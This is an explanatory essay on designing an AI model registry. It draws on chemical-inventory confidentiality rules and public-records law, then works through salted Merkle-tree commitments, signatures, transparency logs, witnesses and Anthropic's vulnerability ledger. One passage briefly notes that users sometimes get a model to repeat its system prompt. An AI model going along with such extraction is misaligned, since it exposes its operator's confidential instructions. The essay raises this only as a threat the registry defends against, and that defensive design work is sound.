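Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), EPA has long kept an inventory of the chemicals that companies may make or import in the United States. If a company shows that a chemical's exact identity is confidential, officials can see the identity, but the public sees a generic name and an identifier instead. A maker of 1-bromopropane, for example, could hide the length of the carbon chain by calling the chemical a bromoalkane. People could still tell the chemical's family and use the identifier to connect documents about it.

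Congress tightened the rules in 2016. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* (CBI is confidential business information), companies must now give reasons for most claims, and EPA has 90 days to decide every identity claim for a chemical on the market. EPA must also review at least a quarter of the other claims, which it does by taking every fourth submission that contains one. If it rejects a claim, it gives the company written reasons. Once the time for an appeal has passed, EPA moves the chemical's real name to the public part of the inventory.

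Most confidentiality claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) expire after ten years unless the company requests an extension and EPA approves it. The first claims reached that limit on June 22, 2026 (EPA, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests*, 2026). EPA must notify companies at least 60 days before a claim expires, and companies must request an extension at least 30 days before it expires (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*). The public TSCA inventory lists the expiry date of each claim that keeps a chemical's identity confidential.

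According to EDF, an environmental group, companies do not have to justify secrecy for details of manufacturing processes, the names of suppliers and customers, exact production volumes, or the identity of a chemical that is not yet on sale. These claims are also exempt from the ten-year expiry. Congress evidently thought that some secrets were so plainly commercial that there was no point in examining each one. An AI registry could treat supplier contracts the same way.

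In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals contained at least one confidentiality claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now rejects few of the claims it reviews. The Environmental Defense Fund found that in one early set of decisions, apparently from 2019, EPA approved 91.3 percent of claims in full and 6.4 percent in part. It approved 609 claims in full, so it rejected about 15 outright.

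These figures could mean that the duty to give reasons deters companies from making weak claims, or that EPA is lenient. Outsiders have no good way to tell which. EDF complained that EPA explained 608 of the 609 approvals with the same sentence, which said only that the claim met the legal requirements. Except for chemical identities, a reader could not learn what kind of information EPA had agreed to hide.

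Identifying entries was also easier for the chemical register than it would be for a model registry. A substance such as 1-bromopropane does not change after a company files its papers, so an identifier assigned by an official is usually enough. A developer can change a model's weights and keep its name, so an assigned identifier alone would not show whether the model is still the one that was registered.

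### When someone requests the file

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a file that a federal agency holds. The agency must release the file unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only some passages, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate them. The fourth exemption protects trade secrets and commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential".

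In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. The owner no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

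If a regulator's filing terms promise confidentiality, it can more easily refuse a request for the file, but under *Monsanto* the same promise may make it expensive to publish the file later. If the terms promise nothing, the regulator remains free to publish but may have weaker grounds for refusing. The sensible course is probably to promise confidentiality item by item, with an end date for each.

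The fourth exemption of the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to withhold a record, and the Trade Secrets Act usually requires it to. A company can also go to court to stop a release. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so that it can object.

Two kinds of registry record could fall outside the exemption. The first is the regulator's own work, such as the results when government staff test a model. Those results were not obtained from a person, so the exemption protects only the parts that would reveal what the developer supplied. The second is material that is dangerous but not commercial, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen. An agency might be able to classify this material, but a registry law that explicitly exempts such records would be safer.

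A file that officials only inspect is much harder to obtain through a public-records request. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers requested the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the government had a right to them but had never obtained them. By the same reasoning, the public normally could not obtain training records that officials read at the developer's office and leave there, although it might be able to obtain the officials' notes. People who favour public access may see this as a loophole, since a regulator could avoid requests by never taking copies.

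The federal act does not cover state agencies, which are subject to their own states' public-records laws. The AI statutes in New York and California exempt those states' confidential AI reports from these laws.

### Can a commitment replace publication?

Whether a cryptographic commitment resolves the conflict between secrecy and publication depends on what the public wants to know.

Sometimes people only need to know that something hasn't changed, such as a safety plan after an accident. A salted commitment then provides most of the benefit of publication without revealing the developer's trade secrets.

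Training data are different. If xAI had replaced its summary with a salted hash of a complete list of sources, an illustrator could not tell from the hash whether Grok had been trained on her drawings. If she sued and obtained the list, she could use the hash to check that the company had not shortened it after she complained, but she would have had to decide to sue without knowing whether she had a case. The summaries under AB 2013 tell her more than a hash would, though Popular AI points out that they may give her only a source and a collection period to look into, because the law does not call for a searchable list of works.

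A buyer who wants to compare two models also needs to read something about their training data. Judge Bernal gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on certain medical data, to decide whether the model is reliable enough.

In intermediate cases, the public needs the answer to one question about a file but not the file itself. CAIDP, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. A regulator could read the confidential file and publish a yes or no. People would have to trust the regulator's answer until the developer published the file or proved the point in some other way.

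Commitments could make disclosure laws harder to defend. A developer might argue in court that California could less intrusively require developers to file their data sources confidentially and publish a hash, and that mandatory summaries are therefore more extensive than necessary. Nobody appears to have made this argument in *X.AI v. Bonta*. California would have a good reply, since its stated aim is to inform consumers, which a hash does not do. A state that described its aim only as "accountability" would have a weaker reply. Legislators who want the public to read certain information should specify in the statute what it is and who will use it.

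### Rules for a registry

The chemical register and the court cases suggest some rules that a registry could adopt.

1. The developer makes a separate claim for each item. It cannot stamp "confidential" on a whole file. Judge Bernal would not accept general statements about the industry, and a regulator shouldn't either.

2. Each claim comes with reasons: what the developer does to keep the item secret, who would gain from seeing it, and how. A senior officer signs a statement that the reasons are true. The developer also supplies a coarser version for the public record, as chemical companies do with generic names.

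3. A claim based on security is separate from a claim based on trade secrecy, because attackers and competitors want different things. The regulator can then review each on its own terms.

4. The regulator decides every claim for the items that matter most to the public, such as data sources and overall test results, and a random sample of the rest. It publishes how many claims it received, approved and rejected for each kind of item, with a reason specific enough that a reader can tell one decision from another.

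5. Every trade-secret claim has an expiry date in the public record. Ten years is too long for most facts about a model. Three years might suit training compute, and five might suit data sources, with extensions for developers that can still show harm. The regulator sends a warning in good time, and if nobody applies, the item becomes public.

6. A developer that disagrees with a decision can appeal before anything is published. If the regulator publishes a real trade secret that it had promised to keep, an arbitrator sets the compensation, so that a dispute over one item does not bring down the whole registry.

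7. Overclaiming costs money. Suppose that hiding an item is worth B to a developer, that the regulator reviews a share p of claims and spots every bad one, and that the fine is F. A false claim pays off on average whenever (1 − p) × B is greater than p × F. If the regulator reviews one claim in four, the fine has to exceed three times B before honesty is the better bet, and if the only penalty is publication, a false claim is always worth trying. Since large fines are hard to impose for an honest mistake, the regulator could keep them for claims that the developer knew to be false. For the others, it could review everything the developer files for the next two years, at the developer's expense.

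## Computing the commitment

Once the regulator has decided what belongs in the confidential file, the developer has to reduce that file to one short value, a hash, for the public record. Computing the hash takes a line of code, and most of the work is ensuring that an official who repeats the calculation years later, on a different computer, gets the same result.

Suppose a developer's model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights take up 2 TB, split into 400 files of 5 GB each. The confidential file contains these weights, the software that runs the model, some test reports and a few individual facts, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

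### Freezing the files

The developer first makes a read-only copy of everything it will register and works only from that copy. Training software repeatedly saves new versions of the weights, and a file that changes after the developer has hashed it no longer matches the commitment.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) notes that an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and its release, so the group also sees value in a second signature at publication. A registry could ask for a commitment at both points. If the developer used the same salts each time, matching commitments would show that nothing had changed in between.

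### Fixing the format

A hash function reads bytes, and the same numbers can be stored as bytes in several ways. In bfloat16, a two-byte format common for weights, the number 1.5 becomes C0 3F on a system that writes the least significant byte first and 3F C0 on one that writes it last. Many Windows programs end each line of text with two characters and Linux programs with one, so opening and saving a text file can change its hash.

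Two configuration files can list the same settings in different orders. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a tool for checking model files before a program loads them. The tool handles differences in order by sorting the entries, and it also removes optional spaces. *TAO* (2025), a design for checking the results of neural networks, sorts the weight arrays by name and hashes each array's raw bytes together with its data type and shape.

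*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) rounds weights to eight decimal places before hashing them, so that small differences in arithmetic between computers don't change the hash. A registry shouldn't do this, because two different models whose weights round to the same values would have the same commitment, and the developer could swap one for the other.

The simplest rule is to hash every file byte for byte, but harmless repackaging then changes the hash. A file in the widely used safetensors format begins with a header that gives the name, data type, shape and position of each tensor (an array of weights), and the weights follow. If a program adds a note to the header, the hash changes even though every weight is the same.

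Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, hash each tensor separately, so its position in the file doesn't affect the commitment. They hash the tensor's bytes, join the result to the tensor's name, type and shape, and hash again. However, everyone who checks the commitment needs software that reads the format the same way, and the commitment doesn't cover free-text notes in the header. For an official record, whole files are probably the better choice because they leave less to disagree about. The developer in the example hashes whole files.

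### Writing the manifest

The manifest lists everything the commitment covers. CoSAI recommends one signed manifest for the whole model, because separately signed files could become mismatched. Somebody could combine March's weights with April's software, and each part would still pass its own check.

The manifest for the example could look like this.

| Item | Pieces to hash | Why it is on the list |
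|---|---|---|
| The manifest itself | 1 | It fixes the list, so nobody can add or drop an item later |
| Weights | 30,000 | They are the largest part of the model and the hardest to replace |
| Tokenizer | 1 | It splits text into the units that the model reads, and with the wrong one the model produces nonsense |
| Model code and configuration | 1 | The same weights can give different answers under different code |
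| System prompt | 1 | These standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, can change its behaviour without any change to the weights |
| Documents | 10 | Test reports, the list of data sources, the safety plan |
| Single facts | 10 | Training compute, parameter count and other values that the developer may have to reveal one at a time |

For each item, the manifest lists the file name, the size in bytes and the position of its pieces. It also lists the developer, the model, the hash function and the version of the formatting rules. The training data would have its own manifest, since it may be far larger than the model, and its commitment would be one of the single facts.

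The developer makes each fact a separate item. If it put training compute and the names of its suppliers in the same document, it couldn't later open one without revealing the other.

### Cutting the weights into chunks

A single hash of 2 TB tells a checker only that the whole matches or doesn't. CoSAI therefore suggests hashing very large files in portions. A chunk of 64 MiB has 67,108,864 bytes, so

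2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 29,800 chunks.

If each file starts a new chunk, the last chunk of each is only partly full and the total rises to 30,000.

When the developer opens part of the weights, it must reveal at least one whole chunk. A 64 MiB chunk has about 34 million parameters. Using 1 MiB chunks would reduce that to about half a million, but there would be 1.9 million chunks to track.

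Chunks also help locate a change. Ali and Cassioli altered single bytes in small test models and compared their tensor-by-tensor method with ordinary 1 MB chunks. In a 1.94 MB model with 80 tensors, their method identified the altered tensor every time, while the chunks left 40.5 candidate tensors on average. Building the tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long with their method. All their files were under 2 MB, however, and the advantage can reverse in a large model. A 16,384 × 16,384 tensor at two bytes per number fills exactly eight 64 MiB chunks, so a chunk would locate the change more precisely than the tensor's name.

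### Adding a salt to each item

Suppose the developer wrote its training compute in the form "2.6e26" and published a plain hash of it. A competitor thinks the figure is between 10^25 and 10^28. At two significant figures, each power of ten has 90 possible values (1.0 to 9.9), so the range has about 270. The competitor hashes them all and finds the match at once.

Several facts put into one unsalted hash can still be easy to guess. If the document also gave the parameter count to two significant figures, between 10^11 and 10^13, the competitor would have 270 × 180 = 48,600 combinations to try, and a laptop could try them all in well under a second.

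A 256-bit salt makes this search infeasible, but only while the salt is secret. Every item and every chunk therefore needs its own salt. If the developer used one salt for every item, opening the first item would reveal it, and the recipient could start guessing the contents of the others.

The salts for 30,000 chunks take up less than 1 MB. The developer can also derive them all from one master key by running the key and each item's number through a keyed hash function, and can then reveal one salt without revealing the rest. The master key has to come from a secure random-number generator, because a competitor could guess a date or a password.

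### Building the tree

The developer now combines all the pieces in a Merkle tree. The hashes at the bottom are the leaves:

leaf(i) = H("leaf" ‖ i ‖ salt(i) ‖ data(i))

It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

node = H("node" ‖ left ‖ right)

The 30,024 leaves give 15,012 nodes, those give 7,506, and after fifteen rounds one value remains. The developer publishes this value, called the root, as the commitment.

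The words "leaf" and "node" stop anyone from passing off a value from the middle of the tree as a piece of the file. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data markets, uses the same kind of labels. It also includes each item's number in the leaf, as does *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training that puts only the Merkle roots of models and datasets on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The numbers prevent reordering. They also solve a problem that arises when there is an odd number of hashes and the leftover hash is paired with itself, which is a common rule. Without the numbers, a list of three items would have the same root as a list of four in which the last item appeared twice.

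The item number and the salt should each have a fixed length. Otherwise item 1 with a salt beginning "23" and item 12 with a salt beginning "3" could produce the same string of bytes.

To show that chunk 12,345 belongs to the committed model, the developer hands over the chunk, its salt and 15 hashes, one for the neighbour at each level. The checker computes the leaf, combines it with the first hash, then the result with the second, and so on up to the root. If the final value equals the public one, the chunk is genuine. At 32 bytes each, the 15 hashes total 480 bytes. With 1 MiB chunks, the tree would have 21 levels and the hashes would total only 672 bytes.

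These proofs are another reason to salt every item. The first hash in a proof is the neighbouring leaf. If the developer opened the model's parameter count and the neighbouring leaf was the hash of an unsalted figure for training compute, the recipient could find that figure in 270 guesses.

An inspector with little time could check a random sample of 300 chunks, which means reading 20 GB instead of 2 TB. If someone had altered 1 percent of all the chunks, the sample would include at least one altered chunk about 95 percent of the time. But if only one chunk had been altered, the sample would miss it 99 percent of the time, so it is safer to hash everything for an official check.

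Computing the commitment doesn't take long. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per parameter, the usual format for that model, the slowest rate is about 250 MB a second. At that rate, a 2 TB model would take about two and a quarter hours.

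A tree also lets many processor cores work at once, since no leaf depends on another. Sixteen cores would finish in under nine minutes if the drives could supply almost 4 GB a second. Gan and Ghodsi used a graphics processor, and their fastest version of the tree ran 11 to 269 times faster than the ordinary method. Even the ordinary method takes little time compared with the weeks or months it can take to train a model.

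Their work also shows why the registry has to prescribe the layout of the tree. One of their versions copies all the layers of a model into one block and splits it into pieces, while another builds a small tree for each layer and joins the results. The two would give different roots for the same weights and hash function.

### When the weights should be recognisable

If the commitment to a model's weights has no salt, anybody with a copy of the model can confirm that it is the registered one, and anybody who reads the registry can see when two entries are for identical weights. The salt isn't needed to stop people from guessing the weights, since nobody can guess 2 TB of them.

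An unsalted hash works well for a model that the public can download, because users can check their copies and the model has no confidential details to protect. It also helps a customer that runs a confidential model on its own computers and wants to check that it received the right model without asking for a salt.

Regulators also have a reason to want recognisable hashes. A company might register one model under two names, perhaps to show the better test results under the second. Matching hashes would expose this, but only if the company was careless, since changing a single weight produces a new hash.

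Publishing an unsalted hash of a secret model can do harm. A thief selling stolen weights could use the hash in an official registry to prove to buyers that the weights are real. The hash could also reveal that a supposedly original product is another company's model under a new name, which the two companies may have agreed to keep confidential. Users sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt, and an unsalted hash of the prompt would let them confirm that they had every word right.

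A registry can get most of the benefit without the harm by publishing the salted root and confidentially giving the regulator an unsalted hash of the weights. The regulator can then look for duplicates and tell investigators whether a copy they have seized is the registered model.

### Choosing the hash function

For ordinary checks, SHA-256 is the obvious choice. It has withstood more than twenty years of attacks, and Gan and Ghodsi note that modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions that speed it up. SHA-3, a later standard, is slower on most processors, but its internal design is so different that a weakness in one function would probably not affect the other. A cautious registry could ask for a root computed with each function, so that a cheat would have to defeat both with the same substitute file.

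The choice is harder if the developer also wants to give zero-knowledge proofs about the model. In Luck and colleagues' scheme, each proof has to show that the hidden model has the claimed property and that the public commitment is to that same model. To show the second, the developer has to recompute the commitment inside the proof.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* explains that proof systems of this kind turn every calculation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers. SHA-256 shuffles and mixes individual bits, which a processor does quickly but which takes a great many steps in such a proof. Each 64-byte block of data takes roughly 25,000 steps in a common type of proof. The example model has 31 billion blocks, so hashing it inside a proof would take close to 800 trillion steps before the developer had proved anything about the model's behaviour.

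Cryptographers have designed other commitments for this purpose. Hash functions such as Poseidon use only the arithmetic that suits a proof and need about a hundredth as many steps. Polynomial commitments treat the data as the coefficients or values of a long polynomial, and the checker tests the polynomial at a few points. According to *Show Me You Comply*, the auditing system Arc, which uses special commitments, is up to 10,000 times faster than hash-based approaches.

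| Method | On an ordinary computer | Inside a zero-knowledge proof | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Fast | Very expensive | Impractical for proofs about large models |
| SHA-3 | Somewhat slower | Very expensive | The same |
| Poseidon and similar hashes | Much slower | About a hundred times cheaper than SHA-256 | Cryptographers have had much less time to look for weaknesses |
| Polynomial commitments | Slow, with heavy arithmetic for every weight | Cheap to check | Some need a secret setup, and some would fail against a large quantum computer |

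Some polynomial commitment schemes start from secret random numbers that the organisers have to destroy. Anyone who kept those numbers could open a registry's commitment as if it had been made to a different model. A commitment that has to hold for twenty years shouldn't depend on every copy having been destroyed.

The developer can publish a SHA-256 root as the model's official identity and a second commitment for proofs. Somebody then has to confirm that both were computed from the same model, or the developer could compute the second from a different, well-behaved model. The easiest way is for an inspector with access to the weights to recompute both from one copy. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer must first convert the weights by a fixed rule, and the inspector has to check that conversion too.

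### Signing the root

A matching hash doesn't show where a file came from. The US Election Assistance Commission warns election officials about this in *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* and advises them to take the reference value only from a trusted source. In a model registry, the developer establishes the origin by signing the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the developer can't easily deny having filed the entry.

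A rival could still copy the root into its own signed entry, but it could not open the commitment. If the true owner opened it, the manifest would show the owner's name.

Common signature methods may not stay secure as long as the hashes, because a large quantum computer could forge the signatures, while SHA-256 would keep an adequate margin of safety. Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) announced an internet standard for using one replacement, ML-DSA, in two common data formats. A registry that expects to open files decades later should probably require a quantum-resistant signature from the start. A signature alone doesn't prove when the developer made the commitment, so the date needs separate evidence.

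### How developers sign models today

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation that a registry could use for part of this work. An OMS signature is a small separate file that lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. One cryptographic signature covers the whole list, and signing doesn't change the model's own files.

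The reference software can hash whole files or parts of files, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). To check a model, it verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed ones. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle platform that signs models automatically on upload.

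Fewer people check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, found that verifying downloads was still a manual step.

OMS was made for models that people download, and its list of hashes has no salts. A developer of a secret model should therefore keep the signature file confidential and publish only a salted hash of it. This would be the easiest way for a company that already signs its models to join a registry, but to reveal one file, the company would have to show the whole list, including the names and hashes of all the other files. The developer should also be careful with the default signing method, because it records each signing in a public log, which could reveal that an unannounced model exists. The software accepts private keys and private logs instead.

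Governments have also begun to ask for hashes in the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software, though compliance is voluntary. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI, which include a hash of the model, the name of the hash function, a hash of each dataset and the signature of whoever wrote the list. Two months later, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, added component hashes and signatures to the minimum contents for software in general.

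The G7 text does not specify exactly what to hash. Its example is "the hash of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so two careful people could record different hashes for the same model. It also allows the author to enter "unknown" if they have no access to the model. A registry could adopt the G7 field names, but it would have to add the formatting rules and the salts. A developer that files its own model has access to it, so it should not enter "unknown" for the hash.

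### Errors and how they show

When a root doesn't match, the checker can't tell why from the root alone, so the developer should also give the regulator the list of leaves, which is less than 1 MB in the example. Together with the sizes in the manifest, the list makes most faults easy to identify.

| Error | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| A program has lengthened the header of one weight file | All 75 leaves of that file differ, because every later byte has moved. The other 29,925 weight leaves match |
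| Somebody has opened a text file and saved it again | One leaf differs, and the file may be a few bytes longer or shorter |
| The checker used another chunk size or order | Every file has the right size, but almost no leaf matches |
| The file no longer contains a listed component | The manifest names an item that nobody can produce |
| The developer never listed a component | Every hash matches, but the model doesn't run, or runs differently |
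| The checker has a compressed copy of the weights | The files are much too small, and no weight leaf matches |
| The developer has lost a salt | The item is there, but nobody can recompute its leaf |

Modelstamp compares file sizes before it computes any hashes. This is good practice with large files, because a wrong size shows up almost immediately and can spare the checker two hours of needless hashing.

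A component that the developer never listed is the hardest to notice. Sometimes the tool causes the omission. The OMS software, for instance, skips files that belong to the version-control program Git by default. The best test is to copy only the listed items to an empty computer, start the model and check whether its answers to a few prompts match those it gave when the developer filed it.

Compressed copies are probably the most common problem. To save memory, companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to about four bits each. This would shrink the example model from 2 TB to about 500 GB. The smaller copy might behave almost the same, but its hashes would not match the original's. A fingerprint based on the model's behaviour might still match, much as the image fingerprints that Balan and colleagues describe survive a change of format.

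A regulator may be unable to check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the results, because the published information can be incomplete. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that none recorded the full software environment that had produced the files. They tried to recreate the four-bit files from four collections that did disclose their other inputs, but could not reproduce any from the published information alone. After working out two missing settings, one for the compiler's arithmetic and one for how strongly to compress each tensor, they recreated seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

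Exact repetition is possible, but the manifest has to record much more than the original weights. Liu and Tsai would include the compression recipe, the calibration data, the software environment, and the tokenizer and other parts that aren't weights. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

A simpler solution for a registry is to have the developer list every compressed copy it runs as a separate item. A 500 GB copy adds about 7,500 leaves, which makes the tree one level deeper and each proof 32 bytes longer. Anyone who later finds that copy in use can match it directly to its listing. The listing doesn't prove that the developer made the copy faithfully from the full weights, so the regulator should test the compressed model as well.

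The developer can't guess a lost salt any more than a competitor can. If it loses the salt for one item but has kept the list of leaves, it can still open all the others. If it derived every salt from a master key and has lost both the key and the salts, it can't open anything. A developer might also falsely claim to have lost the salt for an embarrassing test report, so the regulator should treat a missing salt as it would treat a missing file.

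## Publishing the commitment and fixing its date

The developer now needs to publish the signed root. If it appears on a page of the registry's website with a date beside it, whoever runs the page can change both the root and the date. The developer's signature offers little protection, because a developer that wants to replace the root can sign the new one too.

### Backdated, replaced and split entries

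Suppose a company's model causes an accident on 10 September. The company had no safety plan, so it writes one on the 12th, hashes it and persuades an official to add the hash to the registry with the date 1 June. When a court checks the plan a year later, its hash matches the registry entry despite the false date.

Another company did file a plan in June, but it was embarrassing. An official replaces the plan's published value with the root of a better plan and leaves the date unchanged, so only someone who saved the old page can detect the change.

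A web server can also send one root to the regulator's computers and another to everybody else, which engineers call a split view. Each group sees the same value on every visit, so neither notices that the two groups hold commitments to different models.

### How a transparency log works

Website certificates raised the same problems years ago. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to tell a bank's site from an imitation. If a certificate company issues one for the bank's site to a criminal, the bank may never find out. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, issuers enter their certificates in public logs, which the bank can search for certificates it didn't order.

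*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes the design and notes that such a log could hold any binary data. According to *Right to History* (2026), Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates, and engineers have adapted its structure for encryption keys and software packages in the Go programming language.

A registry's operator would number filings in the order they arrived and never change or delete one. If a developer withdrew or corrected a filing, the operator would add a new entry that referred to the old one. After each batch, the operator would hash all the entries into a Merkle tree, as the developer did with the pieces of its file, and sign the root together with the number of entries and the time. Here is the tree for a log with seven entries, with each hash labeled by the entries it covers.

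```
               1–7 (root)
              /          \
          1–4              5–7
         /   \            /   \
      1–2     3–4      5–6     7
      / \     / \      / \
     1   2   3   4    5   6
```

The operator proves that an entry is in the log the same way the developer proves that a chunk belongs to its model. For entry 4, the operator sends hashes 3, 1–2 and 5–7, and the reader combines them with the entry's own hash to recompute the signed root.

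These inclusion proofs stay short as the log grows. A proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14 hashes, because a tree with 13 levels holds up to 8,192 entries and one with 14 holds up to 16,384. At 32 bytes each, 14 hashes total 448 bytes.

A reader also needs to know that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries on Monday and has seven on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash covering entries 1–4, and on Tuesday the operator sends the hash covering entries 5–7. A reader who kept Monday's root joins it to the new hash, hashes the result and should get Tuesday's root. If the operator had altered entry 2 overnight, Tuesday's tree would contain a different hash for entries 1–4, and the operator could not feasibly find a value that combined with Monday's root to produce Tuesday's.

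The proof is short because Monday's log held four entries, a power of two. If it had held three, the proof would have needed four hashes, covering entry 3, entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–7. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries, which is 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, for 10,000 entries.

A log doesn't prevent false entries, so someone has to watch for them, as banks and other site owners do with certificates. In a model registry, developers could watch for filings in their own names, and journalists could watch for withdrawals. Certificate logs keep out junk by accepting only certificates that trace back to a recognised issuer. A registry could similarly accept only filings signed with a registered developer's key.

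The designers of Certificate Transparency eventually want browsers to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would leave issuers little choice but to take part. If businesses were allowed to use only registered models, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, a customer's software could similarly require an inclusion proof before loading or calling a model.

### Witnesses

The proofs described so far don't rule out a split view, in which a dishonest operator keeps two logs, each with valid signatures and consistency proofs, and shows each to different people. Laurie and colleagues say that readers therefore have to treat the log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy out of scope.

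The usual remedy is to appoint witnesses, independent bodies that each record the last root they saw. When the operator publishes a new root, every witness asks for a consistency proof. If the proof shows that the new log extends the old one, the witness signs the new root and adds the time. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator needs eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three of them must sign both. If readers required only three signatures, one corrupt witness would be enough. But with the stricter rule, any two witnesses that go offline hold up every new root.

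Witnesses also make backdating hard. If they signed a root on 30 June for a log with 6,200 entries, and the safety plan from the example is entry 6,900, the registry received the plan after 30 June, even if the plan has an earlier date. A commercial timestamp service, which signs a hash together with the time, is simpler to use. But a dishonest service can sign a false time, and its customers have no sequence of entries to check that time against.

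The witnesses' job takes little computation because they handle only roots and short proofs. They never see the confidential files.

### Dating a commitment from both sides

A log gives only the latest possible date for a commitment, which may be much older.

To show the earliest time it could have computed the root, the developer can include a value in its manifest that nobody could have known in advance. Public randomness beacons publish such values on a fixed schedule. NIST, the US standards institute, set one up to issue 512 random bits every minute. The developer copies the latest value into the manifest and then computes the root. If the beacon published that value at 9:00 on 1 June and the witnesses signed at 15:00, the developer computed the root during those six hours.

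The developer has to include R in the data it hashes, because a value printed beside the commitment could have been added at any time. Outsiders therefore can't check R until the developer opens the manifest. If the registry wants something outsiders can check immediately, the developer can also put R in the signed public entry. That shows the developer signed the entry after 9:00, though it may have computed the root earlier.

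Even then, R dates only the commitment, not its contents. A developer can copy this morning's value into a manifest that lists a two-year-old test report. To date the test itself, an auditor can use R to select the questions. For example, a fixed rule could turn R into 200 numbers from the auditor's numbered list of 10,000 questions. A transcript with answers to exactly those 200 was very probably made after the beacon published R, unless the developer had seen the list and answered all 10,000 in advance. The auditor also has to specify beforehand which minute's value will be used, or the developer could wait for one that selects easy questions.

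### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already publishes commitments to confidential files about software vulnerabilities on a large scale. Its problem is similar to a model registry's. The company wants to show that it has found a flaw without revealing details that attackers could use before a repair is ready.

Claude Mythos Preview is a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

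A public ledger followed on May 22. By November 2, it listed 7,349 entries, each with a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details (Anthropic, 2026). The public sees more of an entry as the finding moves through the disclosure process.

| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it has sent the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
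| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug, with a page that normally includes the hashed document |
| After a withdrawal | The hash and commitment date stay, marked as withdrawn. If the finding was already public, its identifier stays too |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry. The hashed document is a JSON file with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them. The fields include the project, the exact version of the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings at the time, and a SHA-256 hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Any field whose value was unknown when Anthropic computed the hash contains "null".

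One opened finding, ANT-2026-7DG11TPA, concerns a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that allowed attackers to forge certificates for any website. To check it, a reader downloads the document from the finding's page, saves it as finding.json and runs

openssl dgst -sha3-512 finding.json

The command prints 128 characters, which should match those in the ledger. The reader should hash the file exactly as downloaded, without first saving it in a text editor.

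The reader needs a copy of the ledger that somebody outside Anthropic saved before the finding became public. If the document and the hash both come from today's website, a match doesn't show that the document existed before then, because Anthropic could have computed the hash later.

The list of fields doesn't include a salt. This probably does no harm for most entries, since nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word, but an entry with many null fields would be easier to guess. The finding's identifier is hidden until the end, which provides some protection. However, if its last eight characters are random and each is one of 32 symbols, there are only about a trillion possibilities, and a few graphics cards could try them all. A model registry should include a salt, because its entries may include short facts such as a compute figure.

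### How much the ledger's dates prove

Anthropic says the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider therefore can't use the printed date as evidence of when Anthropic made the commitment.

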